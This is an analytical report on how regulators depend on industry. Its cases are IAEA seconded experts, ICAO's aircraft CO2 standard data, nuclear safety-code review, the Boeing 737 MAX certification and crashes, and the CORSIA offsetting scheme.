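Type A experts may not seek or accept instructions from any government or outside authority. They cannot manage or supervise others, represent the Agency, formulate policy or make decisions, which is a stricter limit than ICAO's. The leaflet does not set out the same prohibitions for types B and C, and refers instead to the conditions in each contract. The Agency requires type A for anyone in its inspection department who needs confidential information about states' nuclear material, so it evidently regards staff status as the stronger protection.

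A company is most likely to place an employee in the secretariat as a type B expert. The leaflet says that "donor States or institutions" may provide these experts. SSTS's *Cost-Free Experts* (2004), from the US government group that oversees technical support for IAEA inspections, uses broader wording, saying that a member state "or an organization within a member state" may pay a type B expert, which could include a reactor vendor. But the offer must come from the donor state in an official written commitment, so a company would need its government to sponsor the expert. This requirement is a real check when the government is independent of the company, but it does little when the government owns the company.

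The American programme is also the best-documented example of how a state chooses these experts. It sponsored over 170 of them between 1977 and 2004. The IAEA sends a request describing the work, and the oversight group decides whether to fund it. A project office then asks the US national laboratories for nominations, advertises the post and uses informal contacts. Sometimes the Agency already has a candidate in mind. The government owns the laboratories, but contractors run most of them, so a laboratory's nominee may formally be a company's employee. The United States typically used type A, which puts the expert under the Agency's staff rules.

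These experts worked on inspections, where the nuclear industry has less at stake than in reactor safety rules, but the programme still shows how funders can keep power over the staff they pay for. Under the 2004 policy, the Agency sent the American office quarterly reports on the experts' tasks, and an extension needed the funder's approval. Under the 2019 leaflet, extensions of type A contracts also depend on the donor state's agreement. An expert who hopes to stay in Vienna can therefore obey the ban on outside instructions and still have a reason to please the funder.

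## Regulators' dependence on industry data

The argument for non-commercial standards assumes that governments can check the technical content of a draft. Even officials with no ties to industry often cannot do this if the regulated firms own the data, models or tests.

Dependence on a firm's data can shape a regulator's conclusions without any lobbying. The regulator may reason soundly from the available figures and still reach the conclusion that the firm's measurements allow. Firms can abuse this position, as Boeing did with its certification documents for the 737 MAX. But the dependence exists even when a firm reports every figure honestly, because the firm also chooses what to measure.

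### What the aircraft CO2 standard measures

The ICAO Assembly asked for a carbon dioxide (CO2) standard for aircraft in 2010. CAEP, ICAO's environmental committee, agreed one at its tenth meeting, CAEP/10, in February 2016. ICAO's *Climate change technology standards* describes it as the first global technology standard for CO2 in any sector. It sets a limit on a "metric value":

metric value = average of (1/SAR) ÷ RGF^0.24

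Specific air range (SAR) is the distance an aircraft flies in cruise per unit of fuel, so 1/SAR is the fuel it burns per kilometre. The average covers three weights typical of normal service. The reference geometric factor (RGF) measures cabin size, so that a longer fuselage does not simply count as inefficiency. Enlarging a cabin by 10 per cent without raising cruise fuel burn would lower the metric value by about 2 per cent. The limit rises with an aircraft's maximum take-off mass.

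CAEP recommended tighter limits at its thirteenth meeting (CAEP/13) in February 2025, and the Council adopted them on 27 March 2026. The dates and levels in the table come from ICAO's technical page and its *New aircraft will face stricter environmental standards*.

| | Agreed in 2016 | Adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New aircraft types | Applies to certification requests from 2020 | 10% tighter for large aircraft and 3% for small ones, from 31 December 2031 |
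| Types already in production | Applies to all new deliveries from 2028, with a limit about 4% looser than for new types | From 2035: no change below 46 tonnes; the 2016 new-type limit from 70 to 115 tonnes; 2% below that limit above 150 tonnes |

### Who supplied the figures

ICAO's *Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2026) lists the sources of the data behind the new limits. CAEP's working groups listed 156 aircraft, of which 137 needed a CO2 value. Manufacturers supplied 115 of these values, and two came from a public European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) database. The other 20 came from Piano, a commercial modelling program that the groups used only with the manufacturers' approval.

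The public database was nearly empty because existing types do not have to meet the standard until 2028. As manufacturers certify more aircraft, governments will depend less on them for performance data on current models, but the dependence on forecasts will last longer. To decide how far a limit could fall, CAEP needed estimates of how much each aircraft could improve, which it calls "technology responses". Manufacturers supplied all of these estimates. They could count only technology that they expected to prove in flight by 2029, and ICAO relied on their report that they had applied this definition consistently. The published charts do not name the aircraft.

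Some of the rules also made these forecasts more cautious. The groups used the same 2029 cut-off for the in-production limit, although that limit applies only from 2035, so the forecasts left out anything engineers might prove between 2029 and 2035. If an aircraft could improve by 6 per cent but needed only 2.5 per cent to pass, the database normally recorded 2.5 per cent.

Governments ran the models that turned these inputs into estimates of emissions and cost. The US Federal Aviation Administration manages one model of the future fleet, and EASA manages another with Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. The two models agreed closely on the scenarios that both ran. This agreement is a good check on the calculations, but it could not reveal errors in the manufacturers' responses, because both models started from those responses.

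The responses also helped the groups choose which limits to analyse. For aircraft in production they chose six, each expressed as a percentage of the 2016 new-type limit. The table shows how many of 92 models manufacturers could keep building from 2035.

| Option | Limit for large / small aircraft | All models | Narrow-body jets | Wide-body jets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% / 102% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
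| A* | 100% / 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 98% / 102% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 95% / 100% | 80% | 72% | 73% |
| D | 93% / 98% | 65% | 48% | 47% |
| D+ | 93% / 98% | 75% | 72% | 53% |

For large aircraft, the limit the Council adopted is nowhere stricter than option B, under which nearly every model survives. Options D and D+ have identical limits and differ only in the forecast technology responses. Changing the responses for roughly nine models raised the share of narrow-body jets that survive from 48 to 72 per cent. A government weighing a 7 per cent cut would therefore have had to know which forecasts to believe, and only the manufacturers had the engineering data to tell which were right.

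The limit for new types is 90 per cent of the old one, midway between the 91 and 89 per cent options that the groups modelled. They interpolated to the midpoint instead of running the models again, and advised caution about some of the interpolated results.

### How much the standard changed

The main independent estimates come from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation that advises environmental regulators. In *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft*, Hameed and Rutherford (2025) used delivery records and the Piano program to estimate metric values for new jets. They found that the average aircraft delivered in 2016 was already 6 per cent better than the limit due in 2028, and that this margin had grown to 8 per cent by 2024. They concluded that the 2028 limit lagged the best technology by about a decade.

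An 8 per cent margin would also cover most of the 2026 changes. The 2035 limit is roughly 4 per cent below the 2028 limit for a typical narrow-body jet and roughly 6 per cent below it for the heaviest aircraft, so the average new aircraft of 2024 seems to have met the 2035 limit eleven years early. Some models do not yet meet it. The Airbus A321XLR, a long-range narrow-body jet that entered service in 2024, beats the 2028 limit by only 3 per cent and would need a small improvement to meet the 2035 one.

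ICCT wants stricter limits, but its estimate uses data and software that anyone can buy, and a government body reached a similar conclusion. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted ICAO's limits into American law and called them "technology-following". Mondaq's *EPA Implements Clean Air Act Authority to Finalize Greenhouse Gas Emission Standards* quotes the agency's forecast that the rule would bring "no costs and no emission reductions". At least one major government understood how little the 2016 standard required, so dependence on industry data cannot fully explain the standard. Governments also accepted the principle that a standard should follow proven technology.

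Manufacturers defend that principle with development times. In 50SKYSHADES's *Airline industry set to show it is serious about CO2* (2016), a reprint of a FlightGlobal article, Boeing's Julie Felgar says that a new aircraft takes seven to ten years to develop and a significant change three to five. On that schedule, technology proven by 2029 would reach customers in the early 2030s, which makes the 2029 cut-off look less arbitrary. Felgar also argued that the standard prevents backsliding and makes manufacturers re-examine old models. Her argument has some merit, since about 5 per cent of the passenger aircraft delivered in 2024 would have failed the 2028 limit.

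Daniel Rutherford of ICCT accepted that new designs need lead time and even thought the 2020 date was too early for them. But most aircraft covered by the 2028 limit would by then have been in production for 10 to 25 years, so lead time did not justify waiting until 2028. Hameed and Rutherford add that a very strict limit on new types could backfire, because manufacturers can avoid it by continuing to sell old designs. By early 2025 nobody had certified an aircraft under the new-type limit, and neither Boeing nor Airbus planned a new narrow-body type before the mid-2030s.

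ICCT therefore recommended a limit for in-production aircraft 15 per cent below the 2028 one, from about 2032. That is 11 or 12 per cent below the 2016 limit for new types, while the strictest in-production option that CAEP modelled was 7 per cent below it. CAEP may have had good reasons not to model a stricter option, since option D already removed a third of aircraft models. But its members had no official estimate of what ICCT's proposal would cost or save.

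### Accident codes and the tests behind them

Nuclear regulators face a harder version of this problem, because nobody can break the main coolant pipe of a working power reactor to see what happens. Vendors predict accidents with computer programs called safety analysis codes. The IAEA's standards recommend how to use such codes, but a national regulator has to judge each one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out its approach in a 2005 guide, and a typical review goes like this:

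1. The vendor selects an accident and the quantity that must stay within a limit. After a loss of coolant, for example, American rules require the metal tubes around the fuel to stay below about 1,204°C.
2. Engineers rank the physical processes that matter most, such as steam holding back the emergency cooling water.
3. The vendor compares the code's predictions with experiments, from tests of one process to scaled-down models of the whole cooling system.
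4. The vendor estimates how wrong the prediction could be in a full-size reactor.
5. The regulator's reviewers question the vendor, sometimes repeat the calculation with their own code, and approve the vendor's code for a stated range of conditions.

Step 4 often relies on a statistical method in which the vendor runs the code 59 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their plausible ranges. The chance that all 59 results fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95^59, or just under 5 per cent, so the highest result is an upper bound on that percentile with 95 per cent confidence. A reviewer can easily check this arithmetic, but the method offers no protection if the vendor set the input ranges too narrowly or the experiments missed an important process. The reviewer needs the test data to find such errors.

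Regulators also rely on industry data for failure rates. If a valve works in all of 300 trials, the data show with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails less than about once in a hundred attempts. Showing a rate below one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. New reactor designs have no such record, so vendors use figures from similar components, and the regulator has to judge how similar they are. Even for existing plants, the NRC has based its average failure rates largely on a database kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American operators' own body.

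### Independent codes and support organisations

Some regulators can repeat a vendor's calculation. The NRC sponsors its own codes, including TRACE for the behaviour of cooling water and MELCOR for severe accidents, and shares them with foreign regulators. Germany's GRS develops ATHLET, a cooling code.

France long had a separate institute, IRSN, to give its nuclear regulator technical advice. The two merged in January 2025 to form the Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Authority (ASNR). IRSN had about 1,700 staff and a budget of nearly €300 million a year, which also paid for research and radiation protection. The merger put the experts and the decision-makers in the same organization, and some IRSN staff opposed it because they feared for the independence of their advice.

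The computer codes used to check industry's safety calculations are not always fully independent of industry. IRSN helped develop CATHARE, the main French cooling code, together with the state's atomic research body, the operator EDF and the reactor builder Framatome. Sharing the work saves money and brings in people who know the plants, but a mistake in the common code could mislead both the operator and its reviewer. Gaps in a vendor's experiments can also affect a separately written code if its developers test it against those experiments.

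Regulators have a stronger check on industry data when they run their own experiments. In the 1990s the NRC sponsored its own tests of Westinghouse's AP600, a design that relied on gravity and natural circulation for emergency cooling, at a large test facility in Japan. Few regulators could pay for that. The IAEA's harmonisation initiative for advanced reactors has tried to spread the cost through NEXSHARE, a network of vendors, laboratories and technical support organisations. Cartas (2023), in *The Nuclear Harmonization and Standardization Initiative (NHSI)*, notes that sharing information about experiments "does not necessarily mean sharing data", and that the parties set the conditions. A regulator may therefore learn of a test without seeing the measurements.

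### Confidential reviews at WANO

Operating experience is the other large source of safety information, and the operators have their own system for sharing it. They founded WANO in 1989, after the Chernobyl accident, and it is an observer in one of the IAEA's advisory groups. Energy Encyclopedia's *International Nuclear Organizations* describes WANO as independent of governments and regulators and says it does not lobby for the industry. Its members send teams of specialists to review one another's plants and exchange reports on what went wrong.

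WANO keeps the reviews confidential so that staff will be frank. A shift supervisor may admit to a visiting colleague that the crew skips a tedious check, but will be less willing to if the admission could lead to a fine or news coverage. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because an outsider would have to compare the confidential reports with the public ones.

The regulators' counterpart is the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the IAEA runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. National authorities report events that hold lessons for other countries. The full reports are also restricted, although the two agencies publish summaries every few years. National rules can be more open. American plants must send the NRC a written report within 60 days of certain kinds of event, and the NRC publishes it.

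INPO voluntarily gave the NRC its reports on events at plants, on condition that the NRC not release them without its consent. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued for access. In 1992 a US federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold the reports because INPO had provided them voluntarily and did not normally make them public. The arrangement gave the NRC more information than it might have obtained by compulsion, but the public could not see that information or judge how the NRC had responded to it.

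### Reducing the dependence

Independent tests are most useful when a rule depends on a single number. ICAO's Dangerous Goods Panel could overrule the battery makers on the charge limit for lithium batteries because it had test data from a government agency. Testing every claim would cost too much, so a regulator has to choose the few that determine the outcome.

Giving regulators a right to raw data would help with the rest, provided it covers failed and abandoned tests as well as those a firm chooses to submit. For the next CO2 standard, CAEP could ask manufacturers how much each aircraft could improve in total, and let independent experts examine a sample of the answers under a confidentiality agreement. ICAO used independent experts in 2019 to review its long-term technology goals. Manufacturers could reasonably object to their rivals seeing the figures, but not to confidential review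 by independent experts.

Mandatory incident reports give regulators and the public a minimum of information that no operator can withhold. They work best for events that are easy to define, such as an emergency shutdown. They are poor at capturing bad habits that have not yet caused an event. Confidential reviews do this better, so there is a case for keeping both.

Regulators also need staff who can interpret the data. A regulator that obtains ten thousand pages of test data but has only two engineers to study them has moved from information dependence to the information capture that Wagner described. Skilled staff are expensive, and industry usually pays more. The NRC recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, which spares taxpayers but gives those companies a reason to press Congress for a smaller agency. A country with one reactor or a handful of airliners could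 not support a large technical staff even with fees. It normally relies on the review by the vendor's home regulator, so its own approval is no more independent than that review.

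## The Boeing 737 MAX and reliance on the home regulator's approval

Aviation has a formal system for relying on the home regulator, so it is a good test of the premise that governments judge for themselves whether firms comply. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both countries had accepted the design because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved it, and the FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

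### How one approval travels

The Chicago Convention and its Annex 8, which covers airworthiness, divide the work between countries. For an airliner that Boeing sells abroad, there are five steps:

1. The FAA certifies the design. The United States is the State of Design, the country with authority over the organisation that designed the aircraft. The FAA compares the design with American airworthiness rules and issues a type certificate.
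2. The buyer's country accepts that certificate or validates it. Validation is a limited review, in which the importing regulator examines selected parts of the design and relies on the FAA for the rest.
3. The country where the airline registers the aircraft issues a certificate of airworthiness for each one.
4. Other countries recognise this certificate under Article 33 when the aircraft flies to them.
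5. If a defect appears later, the FAA sends its safety orders to the countries that have the type on their registers, and each decides how to respond.

Article 33 applies only at the fourth step, where it obliges Malaysia to admit an aircraft that Indonesia has certified. It does not oblige Indonesia to accept Boeing's design. Annex 8 sets broad requirements and leaves the detail to national codes, so a country could repeat the FAA's whole review.

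Bilateral agreements discourage regulators from repeating each other's reviews. Under the agreement between the European Union and the United States, in force since 2011, the validating authority concentrates on new or unusual features and on points where the two sets of rules differ. Countries with few specialists may accept the FAA's certificate with little technical review of their own. Other countries can therefore accept an approval quickly. The FAA certified the first MAX on 8 March 2017, and a Malaysian airline, Malindo Air, was carrying passengers on it in May.

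### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private persons. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, certain Boeing employees decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a Boeing design comply with the rules. Boeing pays them, and they usually work alongside the engineers whose designs they check. An FAA office in the Seattle area supervised them and kept some decisions for itself.

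After the crashes, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes delegating certification decisions to manufacturers as common practice among aviation authorities and does not object to it in principle. But the FAA office overseeing Boeing had delegated a high percentage of the decisions on the MAX to the company. The office also had too few engineers, and some had limited experience of key technical aspects of the aircraft.

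In a 2016 Boeing survey of its delegated employees, 39 per cent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures appear in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. It also documents four instances in which delegated employees failed to represent the FAA's interests, not all of which broke the rules.

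A foreign approval of the MAX could therefore depend on the importing regulator's trust in the FAA, which in turn trusted Boeing employees.

### What MCAS did and how it grew

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier models. This software pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight.

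Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. In March 2016 it extended the system to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The largest movement in one activation rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a component failed.

Boeing's safety case relied on pilots to correct a malfunction quickly. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a problem and three seconds to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so four seconds of unwanted movement came to

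0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

which Boeing assumed a pilot could overcome. A pilot who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees, because MCAS needed only a little over nine seconds to get there. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported the four-second assumption, and it cited a NASA experiment in which working airline pilots took substantially longer.

The probability calculation was also generous. Boeing classed one kind of MCAS failure as hazardous, so its probability could not exceed one in ten million. The safety assessment multiplied the chance of a system failure by one in a thousand to allow for how rarely the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions, so a system failure rate of one in ten thousand was enough to pass. The review team thought this allowance was meant for selecting flight tests and did not belong in the calculation. On both accident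 flights, MCAS activated during the climb after take-off.

### What Boeing left out

The House investigators' records show how information about MCAS and its sensors stayed inside Boeing:

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic" | Investigators found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or pilots |
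| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might bring more certification work and training | A delegated employee agreed to the plan |
| December 2015 | A delegated employee asked whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS | Boeing kept the single-sensor design |
| March 2016 | Managers approved the stronger, low-speed version | Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the crew manual, and the FAA agreed without knowing about the change |
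| August 2017 | Boeing reported to its supplier that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft | Boeing did not acknowledge the fault until after the first crash |

It is unclear whether anyone coordinated the two steps in March 2016, but the commercial motive is easier to document. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally agreed that pilots would not need simulator training.

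According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS", but different groups had received fragments of information about it. Staff may therefore have been unable to put the fragments together. The review team thought FAA specialists would probably have demanded a separate analysis of this new use of the stabiliser if they had known the details.

### The two crashes and the investigations

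On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew flew a 737 MAX with a faulty replacement sensor from Denpasar to Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down until a third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to switch off electric power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. The next morning a different crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta as flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 false readings triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board.

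Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, summarises their conclusion as saying that Boeing was the catalyst for the disaster, but that other factors were also needed. The investigators criticised the assumptions about pilots, MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its absence from the manuals. They also pointed to the missing log entry and the incorrect calibration of the replacement sensor, which an American workshop had repaired. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) also lists a lack of proper pilot training among the main causes.

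Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributed the second crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS. American and French investigators who had taken part in the investigation objected that the report said too little about the crew's performance. Ethiopia, as the airline's owner, and the United States, as Boeing's home country, both had an interest in the outcome. The French objection carries more weight because France is home to Airbus and has no reason to protect Boeing. Even if the objections are right, MCAS was still a cause of both crashes.

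The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure went further and attributed the FAA's poor oversight to "regulatory capture". Carpenter and Moss would require evidence that industry deliberately moved the regulator away from the public interest before calling this capture. For MCAS, the evidence fits deception better than capture, since Boeing would have had little need to hide the system from a regulator that already took its side. In a 2021 settlement with American prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on training. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

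Some of the committee's other findings are better evidence of capture. FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing on lightning protection for its 787 airliner. An internal FAA survey found that many safety staff thought their senior leaders cared too much about industry's business goals.

A draft FAA review from February 2019, after the first crash, found that MCAS complied with the rules. If that was right, a foreign government that had carefully checked the aircraft's compliance itself could also have approved it.

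### What importing regulators asked before approval

Some importing regulators did ask questions. EASA, the European Union's regulator, noticed that the electric switches on the control column could not adjust the stabiliser in every flight condition, so pilots might have to turn a wheel by hand. It accepted the design on the understanding that manuals and training would cover this. The wheel gets harder to turn as speed increases, and on flight 302 the crew tried it but could not move the stabiliser back.

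Canadian officials asked how the aircraft behaved near a stall and approved it in 2017 with that question still open. Brazil's regulator listed MCAS among the differences that pilots had to learn about, although the FAA had let Boeing remove it from the manual. An importing regulator could therefore learn that MCAS existed, but Brazil's knowledge of the system did not lead anyone to discover how dangerous it was.

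One reason may be that the main authorities had harmonised their rules on modified aircraft. These rules let a manufacturer add to an old design and prove compliance only for the changes and the areas they affect. Boeing had first certified the 737 in 1967. MCAS depended on the angle-of-attack sensors, but the sensors had not changed from the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so the review did not have to reconsider them. The rules did not require a check of old parts that could affect a new one. A second authority applying the same rules could easily have missed the same problem.

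Boeing also opposed foreign demands for more training. Its chief technical pilot wrote in March 2017 that the company would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require simulator sessions. In June 2017, 16 months before the Lion Air crash, he learned that the airline might want the sessions and complained to a colleague that he was trying to work out how to undo this.

### Who grounded the aircraft first

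After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reminded pilots how to handle an unwanted stabiliser movement but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing prepared new software. In an internal analysis in December 2018, the FAA predicted about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes.

The second crash reversed the usual order, in which other countries follow the State of Design:

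| Date in March 2019 | Authorities that grounded the MAX | What the FAA did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | China and Indonesia | Told other countries that the aircraft could keep flying |
| 12 | Australia, Britain, Malaysia, Oman, Singapore and the European Union, among others | Announced that it had "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" |
| 13 | Canada, then the United States | Grounded it at 3 p.m. |

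Only 74 of the 387 aircraft in service belonged to American airlines, so foreign governments had direct authority over about four fifths of the fleet. They grounded the aircraft without proof that the two crashes had the same cause. The FAA waited for data, and Boeing supplied some on 13 March. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, recalled that Boeing staff showed him flight traces from both accidents and told him about a part found at the crash site. He then went to tell the acting administrator that the fleet had to be grounded. New satellite data also reached the FAA that morning.

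The groundings show that governments had kept the power to judge the aircraft's safety for themselves. Most had not used that power to examine MCAS before the aircraft entered service. Such an examination would have required engineers and test data, while a grounding required only a quick precautionary order.

### What Europe and Canada demanded before return

EASA set four conditions for letting the MAX fly again:

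- EASA itself would approve Boeing's design changes, with no delegation.
- EASA would carry out a broader review of the flight controls, beyond MCAS.
- Boeing and the FAA would have to show that they understood the accidents.
- Pilots would need adequate training.

EASA then flew its own tests in September 2020. A Canadian official had suggested removing MCAS altogether, but the regulators kept a redesigned version.

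The FAA's review identified the software's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated activations as separate safety issues (FAA 2021). The redesigned software compares both sensors and activates only once for each event, and pilots can overcome it with the control column. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020 and required simulator training. Canada and Europe followed in January 2021. Both let crews silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, a step the FAA's procedures did not include. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

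EASA also pressed for another source of angle-of-attack information, and Boeing agreed to develop one. These demands are the strongest evidence in this case that an importing regulator can exercise independent judgement. But EASA represents a large market and has experience certifying Airbus aircraft, and Ethiopia could not easily have made the same demands.

### Did Boeing need influence at ICAO?

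The US regulator's review of the 737 MAX was weak, but the aircraft entered service abroad because other governments accepted the result. The investigations did not accuse Boeing of shaping an ICAO standard, and airlines in Indonesia and Ethiopia would still have received the aircraft if every ICAO vote had been free of industry influence.

That inference needs some qualification, because Article 33 did not force Indonesia or Ethiopia to accept the design. The recognition rule alone therefore does not explain how the failure spread abroad. The two countries' limited capacity, the bilateral agreements and the FAA's reputation were much of the reason, and Boeing also campaigned abroad against simulator training. The rules on modified aircraft and pilot reaction times had gaps, so poor application of the rules was only part of the failure. ICAO could have written stricter standards in both areas,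 but they would not have helped if Boeing had still withheld the relevant information.

The case for recognition is still strong. If every country repeated the FAA's review, manufacturers would have to answer the same questions dozens of times, and specialists would have less time for new risks. Many countries don't have enough specialists to repeat the review, so their realistic alternatives to recognition are to buy no foreign airliners or to approve them after a superficial inspection.

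The safety record supports recognition too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and only one airline passenger death in the United States in more than ten years. Regulators used recognition and delegation throughout. Engines, training and air traffic control also improved, so it is unclear from this record how much either practice contributed, but the record makes it hard to argue that the system fails in general.

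It would be more practical for several authorities to share a second review of the parts where a mistake would be catastrophic, so that a small country could draw on more than one regulator's judgement. The crashes have already weakened the habit of following one regulator. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the joint review's findings a blow to the FAA's "long-established primacy".

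### From the 2020 law to the MAX 10

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and allows fines for firms that interfere with those employees' work. Manufacturers must give the FAA more information about safety-critical systems, and the FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind such a system before delegating a decision on it. These provisions address the specific failures in the MAX review, but the employees who act for the FAA are still on the manufacturer's payroll.

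Oversight of the factory was a separate weakness. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight, injuring several people but killing nobody. Boeing workers had removed the panel during a repair and put it back without the four bolts needed to hold it in place. American accident investigators blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of its workers, and also criticised the FAA's oversight. Even a thorough review of the design by a foreign regulator would not have found the missing bolts, because the regulator had no inspectors on the production line.

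This time the FAA grounded the affected aircraft the next day, and foreign airlines with the same version, including Panama's Copa, stopped flying theirs. The FAA also limited MAX production. In 2019 it had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and in September 2025 it gave back part of that authority, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. EASA has said that it will examine safety-critical parts of American designs more closely itself during validation, so regulators are changing how they use their existing agreements.

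The last two versions of the MAX were certified in 2026. The FAA approved the MAX 7 in August (Werner 2026, *Boeing's Smallest 737 Max Variant Finally Achieves FAA Certification*) and the MAX 10 on 20 October, after nearly 1,000 test flights. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, the MAX 10 is the first commercial aircraft to go through the full requirements of the 2020 law. Boeing had 1,555 orders for it from more than 30 customers. WestJet is due to receive the first one in 2027 (Werner 2026, *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*). Because WestJet is Canadian, Canada's regulator also has to accept the design.

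The 2020 law would have required a modern crew-alerting system on any airliner certified after December 2022. The 737 is the only Boeing airliner family without one, because the FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that adding it to the MAX was impractical and too expensive. Congress exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10 in 2022 but required other improvements, including better protection against false angle-of-attack readings, which EASA had sought, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Newly certificated 737s must have these improvements from October 2027. MAX aircraft already in service have until October 2029, more than ten years after the second crash.

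## The airline industry and CORSIA, ICAO's carbon offsetting scheme

The MAX entered service abroad without any ICAO vote on its design, but ICAO's member governments did vote on aviation's carbon emissions. Both the airlines' main request and the decision that followed are public. We can therefore use the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA) to test all four premises on one outcome, the level of emissions above which airlines have to pay.

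### How CORSIA works

Governments leave emissions from international flights out of their national totals, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave ICAO the job of dealing with these emissions. According to CMS's *EU adjusts CORSIA baseline for CO2 emissions for aviation to 2019 only* (2020), ICAO's Assembly set a goal in 2010 of holding net emissions at their 2020 level, and adopted CORSIA in 2016 to reach it. Because the goal is for net emissions, airlines may emit more as long as they pay for equal cuts elsewhere.

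The scheme works in four steps:

1. An airline reports its emissions from international flights, and an accredited verifier checks the report. The airline's government makes a rough check of its own and sends the figures to ICAO.
2. ICAO adds up the emissions on all routes between two participating states, compares the total with a baseline, and publishes the sector's growth factor.
3. The government multiplies each airline's emissions on those routes by the factor. The result is the number of tonnes the airline must offset.
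4. After each three-year period, the airline buys that many carbon credits and cancels them so that nobody else can use them.

The factor is the share of the year's emissions that lies above the baseline:

growth factor = (emissions in the year − baseline) ÷ emissions in the year

CORSIA's sector growth factor, the share of covered emissions that an airline must offset, is zero if the sector's emissions are below the baseline. It was about 0.154 for 2024, according to Uniting Aviation's *Airlines are about to receive their first carbon offsetting requirements*, so an airline that emitted a million tonnes on covered routes that year owes about 154,000 credits. An airline that has shrunk since 2019 owes the same share as one that has doubled in size. An airline's own growth will count only from 2033, and then for 15 per cent of the calculation.

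Each credit represents one tonne of CO2 that a project has avoided or removed, for example by protecting a forest. The ICAO Council decides which programmes may issue credits for CORSIA, on the advice of a Technical Advisory Body. ICAO (2026) listed ten approved programmes for 2024 to 2026. The country that hosts the project must also authorise the credits in writing and promise not to count the same reduction towards its own target under the Paris Agreement. Airlines can reduce the number of credits they need by using approved low-carbon fuels.

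| Phase | States taking part | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2021–2023 | Volunteers, 88 of them in 2021 | 2019 emissions |
| First, 2024–2026 | Volunteers | 85% of 2019 emissions |
| Second, 2027–2035 | States with large aviation sectors, plus volunteers, 134 in all in 2027 | 85% of 2019 emissions |

ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter* (2026) defines a large aviation sector as one that had more than 0.5 per cent of world traffic in 2018 or was among the largest sectors that together made up 90 per cent of it. The poorest countries, small islands and landlocked developing countries are exempt unless they volunteer.

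### Why airlines wanted a single global scheme

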